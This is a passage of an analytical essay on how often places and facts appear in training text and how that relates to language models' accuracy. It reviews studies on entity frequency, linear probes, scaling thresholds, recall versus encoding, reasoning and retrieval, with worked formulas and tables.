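Testing this would require counts for individual towns, which are much harder to get than counts for countries. The Swiss town of Fully is one of many places whose names are also ordinary words. *Geocoding multilingual texts* lists places called And in Iran, To in Ghana, Are in Nigeria and But in Afghanistan, and its software ignores 5,489 place names because they look like ordinary words or first names. This avoids false matches but leaves those places without a count.

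Towns also share names with each other. In the database used in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17 per cent of 51,249 place names belong to more than one place. Within the United States, 56 per cent of names are shared with another American place, compared with 9 per cent within Brazil. A simple search for a name would therefore overstate the coverage of American towns more than that of Brazilian ones.

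Errors in the counts also weaken any correlation with a model's mistakes. If the counting errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation · √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real coverage. If half the variation is error, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35. Using a country's count for each of its towns has a similar effect, because it gives Lagos and an obscure Nigerian village the same coverage. The mild correlation on the map of Godey and colleagues may therefore understate how much coverage matters.

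One way around the problem is to keep only unambiguous names. For a test of birthdays, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) counts people's names in 3.6 billion words of web text and keeps only those that lead directly to one person's Wikipedia page. It sorts the people into four groups of 100, from names with 5 to 19 mentions to names with at least 2,000. Each person has a counterpart in every other group with exactly the same date of birth, so the dates themselves cannot cause a difference in accuracy between the groups. The same design would work for towns at the same latitude or mountains of the same height, and would separate the effect of rarity from that of extreme values.

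Another way is to require some evidence that a document is about the right subject. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied which foods and clothes a model associates with 110 cultures. They compared how often a document names one culture with how often it names all the others:

log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of other cultures)

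A document that mentions Japan six times and other cultures four times scores 0.58. It counts as evidence that kimonos are Japanese if *Japan* and *kimono* occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most the model reads at once. A document with three mentions of Japan and five of other cultures scores −0.74 and counts only if the two words are at most two sentences apart. Documents that score below −1 do not count.

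Li, Goel and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, an open model with searchable training text. The model had apparently memorised more foods and clothing items for cultures that appear in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Some of this correlation is built into the method, which counts a food as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture. For cultures with fewer documents about food, the model more often named dishes that belong to other cultures (a correlation of −0.52). A model with little text about a country may fill the gap with facts about better-covered countries.

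### Counting the fact as well as the name

A model knows some facts about a country and not others, probably because the training text mentions the country together with some answers more often than with others. Claude Opus 5, for instance, did far better on African politics than on official statistics for the same 54 countries. How often each country is named cannot explain that difference.

Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two terms of a fact, such as *France* and *Paris*, appear in the same stretch of training text. They did this for 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For OLMo, they searched the same sequences of text that the model received in training. Counting pairs within whole documents instead gave slightly higher numbers but almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99.

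They then tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for the model's own processing of each kind of fact. Suppose the model is completing "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state for *Miles Davis* at a middle layer and o the final hidden state, from which the model produces *trumpet*. The formula is

o ≈ W·s + b

The table of weights W describes how a small change in s changes o, averaged over eight examples. If the formula is good, running it backwards should show how to edit s so that the model answers *guitar*. Merullo and colleagues call the share of such edits that succeed *causality*, and treat a relation that scores above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

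The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appear together, compared with 0.66 for how often the first term appears and 0.59 for the second. This supports counting how often a fact appears in the text rather than how often a name does. Above a certain average count, nearly every kind of fact had a high causality score.

| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances needed |
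|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

These thresholds are averages for a whole kind of fact, so they do not mean that *Burkina Faso* must appear with *Ouagadougou* 1,000 times in the training text. If ten capitals each appear 10,000 times with their countries and ninety appear 10 times each, the average is just over 1,000. A formula that works for the common capitals might also work for the rare ones.

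A model can give the right answer without a linear formula. Stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average in the training text, and causality for them was 44 per cent. Yet given five solved examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time. If the same is true of locations, a linear probe could fail on rare places that the model can locate when asked.

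Most companies do not publish their training text, so Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from the model itself how often a term appears in that text. They trained a predictor on OLMo's linear formulas and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for always guessing the average. Individual estimates are too rough to measure how well the training text covers a single town. *Princess Diana*, for example, appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry.

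### Separating coverage from wealth and fame

Countries that English-language text often mentions tend to be rich, to use English widely and to keep good records. Any of these could reduce a model's errors. Adding them all to a regression helps less than one might hope. If mentions and GDP correlate at ρ, the variance of the estimated effect of each is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When mentions and wealth have a correlation of 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 5.3, so data on 200 countries are about as informative as data on 38 countries in which the two are uncorrelated.

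Comparing towns within one country is better, because they share a national economy and usually an official language. But it does not control for fame, since the better-known town is likely to have more mentions. The finding in GeoTemp that accuracy is lower for less predictable city names has the same weakness.

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A country's wealth and fame do not change between stages, but the number of times it has appeared in the training text does. Kinds of fact that had passed the threshold by an early stage usually had high causality at that stage, while rarer kinds reached high causality later or not at all. This makes it unlikely that the correlation comes only from differences between famous and obscure subjects. Merullo and colleagues still make no causal claim, because they did not train models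 on altered text.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose steeply with the count. They then removed the relevant documents for some of the questions and trained a new model on the rest, and its accuracy on those questions fell. This is the strongest evidence that coverage itself matters, because the subjects were as famous as before and only the text had changed. They also extrapolated from the models of the time and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. That estimate assumes that only size changes, and developers have since changed much else.

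A similar experiment on places could use static embeddings, which take far less computing power to train than a language model. One could delete mentions of Swedish towns at random until they were as rare as Ghanaian towns of the same size, then retrain the embeddings and refit the map. Any advantage in accuracy that the Swedish towns kept would probably come from regional vocabulary rather than the number of mentions.

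### Figures in tables and figures in sentences

The format of the source may matter as well as the amount of text. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models do badly on Nigerian statistics because the figures are in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. Every figure in their test is public, but a figure can be freely available online and still hardly appear in the training text.

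Common cleaning rules could remove tables of numbers even from ordinary web pages. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini list the rules used to build C4, a web collection that many developers have trained on. One rule deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, so it would remove a table row ending in a number but keep a punctuated sentence reporting the same number. Other collections reject pages with too few common words such as *the* and *of*, which also makes tables less likely to be included.

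But British and American statistics come in tables too, and the models answered about half of those questions correctly. The hypothesis can explain the gap between countries only if people restate more British figures than Nigerian ones in sentences. That is likely, since British newspapers report each new release from the statistics office and many other sites repeat the story. The explanation then depends on the amount of text as well as its form, because too few people restate Nigeria's figures in prose.

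The PDF format is also unlikely to explain all the errors. For the test of all 54 African countries, Afolabi and colleagues took the statistics from online databases, including the World Bank's, and Claude Opus 5 still got only 26 per cent right. Numbers may be harder for models to recall than names. The models did far better on the eleven questions about Nigeria's statistical system, which were also the only Nigerian questions whose answers were not numbers.

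Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, speculate that how a text presents a fact has little effect on whether a model forms a linear formula for it. They did not test this idea, and they studied names rather than numbers.

Counting joint appearances would be inconclusive, because a number such as 4.8 appears in many documents that have nothing to do with fertility in Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues propose adding statistical tables to a model's training text and seeing whether its accuracy improves. That would show whether the figures are missing, but not whether their form matters. A more informative test would take several hundred figures that a model gets wrong and divide them at random into three groups. The model would train on one group as tables and another as plain sentences, with each figure repeated equally often, and would never see the third. If only the sentences helped, the problem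 would be the form of the figures. If tables helped just as much, the models would mainly need to see the figures more often. The same test should be run on British figures that the model gets wrong, to check whether Nigerian figures are harder to learn even when they appear equally often and in the same form.

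## Whether larger models close the gaps

A larger model can learn more from the same text. If it needs fewer mentions to learn a fact, it should improve most on rare names once models already know the common ones. Some researchers have found that size helps mainly with popular entities, and others that the largest models store nearly every fact tested, but both findings can be right.

### A gap that widens before it narrows

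Suppose that a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, f, and on a threshold, T:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ T)))

Accuracy is 50 per cent when f equals the threshold T, which is lower for larger models. The table compares a fact that appears 100,000 times with one that appears 1,000 times.

| Threshold | Common fact (%) | Rare fact (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates, rare to common |
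|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 76 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 12 | 48 |

The gap widens from the small model to the medium one and narrows from the medium model to the large one, so conclusions about the effect of size depend on which two models researchers compare.

The ratio of the rare fact's error rate to the common fact's keeps rising towards about 55, because the common fact's errors disappear faster. Something similar may explain why Godey and colleagues found errors falling on every continent while the Gini coefficient rose.

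A fact that never appears in the text has an f of 0, and its accuracy is 0 at every threshold. A real model might still output the fact by chance or infer it from others, but adding parameters does not let it store a fact that is missing from the text.

### Popular and rare entities in older models

Early results resemble the first step in the table. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It is a set of 14,000 questions about entities whose popularity they measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, GPT-Neo scored 15 per cent with 6 billion parameters and 16 per cent with 20 billion, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. Accuracy on all the questions rose from 25 per cent with the 20-billion GPT-Neo to 35 per cent with GPT-3, which implies a gain of about 13 points on the more popular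 entities, compared with 3 on the least popular.

Guessing makes the low scores hard to interpret. Some questions ask for a country or a colour, and models often guessed from the form of a name or gave the most common answer. If guesses account for 10 of the 15 points, real knowledge of the least popular entities nearly doubled, from 5 to 9 per cent.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted the entities in 18,000 questions by popularity. The head contains the most popular entities, which together account for a third of all page views, votes or recorded facts. The least popular entities, which account for the last third, form the tail and include 99.9 per cent of the titles in their film database.

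| | Head (%) | Tail (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio, head to tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 19.0 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 25.9 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 40.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 2.1 |

The gap between the two accuracies grew in points while their ratio fell, as it does between the small and medium models in the invented example. Factors other than size also contributed. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA did slightly better than the 65-billion-parameter one, although both trained on the same text, and GPT-4 differs from LLaMA in much more than size.

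### The threshold in newer models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured something close to the invented threshold. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference for accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that Smith co-founded checked the references for accuracy, and its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 94 per cent of the time.

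For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of papers on the topic. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores. Setting z to 0 gives the number of papers a topic needs for a model to score 0.5.

The table shows that threshold at several model sizes, along with the formula's scores for climate change (about 1.2 million papers) and preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 papers). The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models used in the fit.

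| Parameters (billions) | Papers needed for a score of 0.5 | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 million | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 220,000 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 | 780 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, the gap between these topics peaks at nearly 0.5 in a model with about 200 billion parameters and then narrows slowly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are roughly a hundred times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula.

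Comparing these two topics probably exaggerates how poorly models do on topics with few papers. To give ten good references on rural school dropout, a model has to cite almost a third of the existing papers, whereas for climate change it can cite the ten most famous. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of papers, so rural school dropout looks more like an exception for this model than part of a trend.

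The number of papers on a topic is also a poor measure of how often the training text repeats a particular fact, since a larger topic mostly has more papers to know. Citation counts are a better measure. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version, so the larger model was recalling less famous work.

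*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) covers a wider range of facts and models. Li divided 1,400 questions into seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Level of obscurity | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
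| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

The largest gains are at the middle levels, as expected if the threshold moves. Some of this pattern is built in, because Li set each question's level by which of six increasingly capable models first answered it correctly. But OpenAI's models, which were not among the six, also kept improving on obscure facts. At level 6, GPT-5 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 67 per cent. At level 7, the strongest models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

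Improvements in training over time do not seem to substitute for size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is less than 2 points a year, compared with about 15 for a tenfold increase in parameters. Li may have missed a modest improvement, because some newer models decline to answer more often and Li counts that as a failure.

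### Facts that models store but cannot recall

A model that answers wrongly may still have learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts that models haven't learned from those they have learned but can't recall. They tested 13 models, from a Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

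To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears, usually about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. Each model answered eight times, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were right in either version. They switched off extended reasoning so that a model could not work out the answer.

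To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two about the bassist's name and two about which band he helped form. The model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other strongest models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent according to the paper's introduction, or 26 to 34 per cent according to its results section. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent.

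In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common, peaking at 40 per cent of facts when the models answered without reasoning, because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could fail to recall.

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

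| | Most viewed pages (%) | Least viewed pages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning, if encoded | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning, if encoded | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

In other models the recall gap was often more than 25 points. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that Gemini both encodes and recalls, about 84 per cent for the popular pages and 60 per cent for the obscure ones. Differences in encoding account for only about 4 points of this 24-point gap.

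Reasoning cuts Gemini's gap between popular and obscure facts by two fifths in points, but raises the ratio of failures on obscure facts to failures on popular ones from 2.4 to 4. As with model size, whether reasoning narrows the gap depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The recall test exaggerates the contrast because it is much stricter than the encoding test. A fact counts as encoded with one success out of two, but as recalled only with four out of four. If the four answers were independent, success rates of 96 and 89 per cent on each question would produce the 85 and 63 per cent in the table, turning a gap of 7 points per question into one of 21. The answers are surely not independent, so the real gap per question is probably between 7 and 21 points.

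Requiring a model to answer in both directions also affects the results, because GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder, which suggests that the model had stored the link but could not always produce the name.

Models trained to reason recovered, by reasoning, 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. The questions don't require several steps, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. The benefit may depend on training the model to reason. When they prompted Gemma 3 to think step by step, it was more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently.

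### Wikipedia facts and Nigerian statistics

The strongest models encode at least 95 per cent of Calderon and colleagues' facts, but no model tested by Afolabi and colleagues scored above 31 per cent on Nigerian statistics. Most of the difference probably comes from the sources. Even Calderon and colleagues' least popular facts have an English Wikipedia page, which developers are likely to include in training and which other websites copy. Most of the Nigerian answers are numbers in the tables of one recent survey report. An obscure Wikipedia page may be well above a large model's threshold while such a table is far below it.

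The Nigerian questions also test only recall. Asking for answers in English does not solve this, because a model with a recall problem would fail in English as well. A better test would give models the text of the survey report up to a figure and ask them to continue. If they supplied the right number, they would have learned the figure, and reasoning might help them recall it. Failure on nearly every figure would mean that the gap exists because the models never learned the figures.

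Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models do better on Nigerian facts but fall further behind on them relative to British and American facts, although the paper concludes that scale does not help with Nigerian facts. In English, the three strongest models average 28 per cent on Nigeria and the other five average 15. On British and American facts, the strongest three score 66 to 79 per cent, so the other five must average between 31 and 41. The stronger models are therefore roughly twice as accurate on all three countries, and the gap between Nigeria and the other two roughly doubles in percentage points.

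Neither study isolates the effect of size. Afolabi and colleagues compare models from different developers, and the sizes of the three strongest are not public. Calderon and colleagues could compare several known sizes only within the Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 27 billion parameters.

The gap has nearly closed for some facts about Africa. Claude Opus 5 scored so high on African culture and politics that it had little room to do better on the same kinds of question about any other continent. But on the list questions that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published in October 2026, every family of models still did worst on Africa and Asia. Larger models now know the best-known facts about poorer regions but still miss many less familiar ones.

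### More parameters, more text, reasoning or retrieval

Adding parameters is an inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare facts. It helps most with facts near the threshold, so a tenfold larger model gains 30 points at Li's fourth level of obscurity and 2 at the seventh. It also improves accuracy on every other kind of fact, so the gap can grow even as accuracy on rare facts improves.

Extra text about neglected places can target the facts that need it. In the invented example, if the rare fact appears 100 times as often, the accuracy of the model with a threshold of 10,000 on that fact rises from 12 to 88 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 100 would raise it by the same amount, but adding text leaves the common fact at 88 per cent, so the gap closes by every measure.

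Storage should not be an obstacle. Li cites estimates that a model can store two to four bits per parameter, and estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. A million founding years for African schools and hospitals would take 9 million bits, less than 0.1 per cent of that capacity. Storing the names and their links to the dates would take more, but probably still a small part of the total.

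The evidence that adding text would close the gaps is indirect. Kandpal and colleagues showed that removing documents lowers accuracy on the facts in them, which suggests that adding documents would raise it. The models adapted to Nigerian languages are not a good test, because their developers aimed to improve performance in those languages rather than recall of survey figures. None of the studies in this section adds text about a neglected region and measures whether its gap closes.

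Reasoning can help without retraining, but mainly with facts the model has already stored. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of 2.3 points, with the largest gains at the third and fourth levels and none at the seventh. The seventh level consists of questions that even Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer, so there may have been little for reasoning to recover. Calderon and colleagues report a much larger gain for obscure facts, which is consistent with Li's result because Gemini 3 Pro had encoded those facts.

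Reasoning can also help when a model knows a fact in one form and a user needs it in another. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for countries' GDP per person in 112 currencies. The models were most accurate in US dollars and least accurate in the currencies of low-income countries. This disadvantage almost disappeared when the largest models converted the figures step by step. However, the longer answers cost more, with a figure in Eritrean nakfa costing up to 300 per cent more than one in dollars. People in poorer countries may therefore pay more for an equally accurate answer.

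Retrieval produces the largest improvements if it finds the right document. Even Ministral 3 3B did slightly better on Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's questions when given the Wikipedia page behind each one than GPT-5.4 did without the pages.

A real search sometimes misleads the model. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search, which corrected its answers to 17 per cent of the PopQA questions but spoiled its answers to another 10 per cent. The passage contained the right answer in 88 per cent of the corrected cases and only 14 per cent of the spoiled ones. Searching only for unpopular entities worked better. The best system using this rule scored 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike.

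A search tool can make up for sparse training text only where someone has published the fact in a form the tool can find. For neglected regions, a suitable document may not exist or may be hard to find, which is probably why searching Wikipedia did not help with African news claims.

Reasoning and retrieval also leave the usual recovered map unchanged, because a probe reads the hidden state for a town's name before the model has reasoned or searched. This makes the probe more like the recall test than the encoding test. A model might correctly complete a Wikipedia sentence about where an obscure town lies even if the name alone doesn't bring that location into the hidden state. Researchers could check by comparing the probe's results with the model's sentence completions for the same towns. If the model completed most of the sentences correctly, the errors on the map would exaggerate how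 little it had learned about those places.
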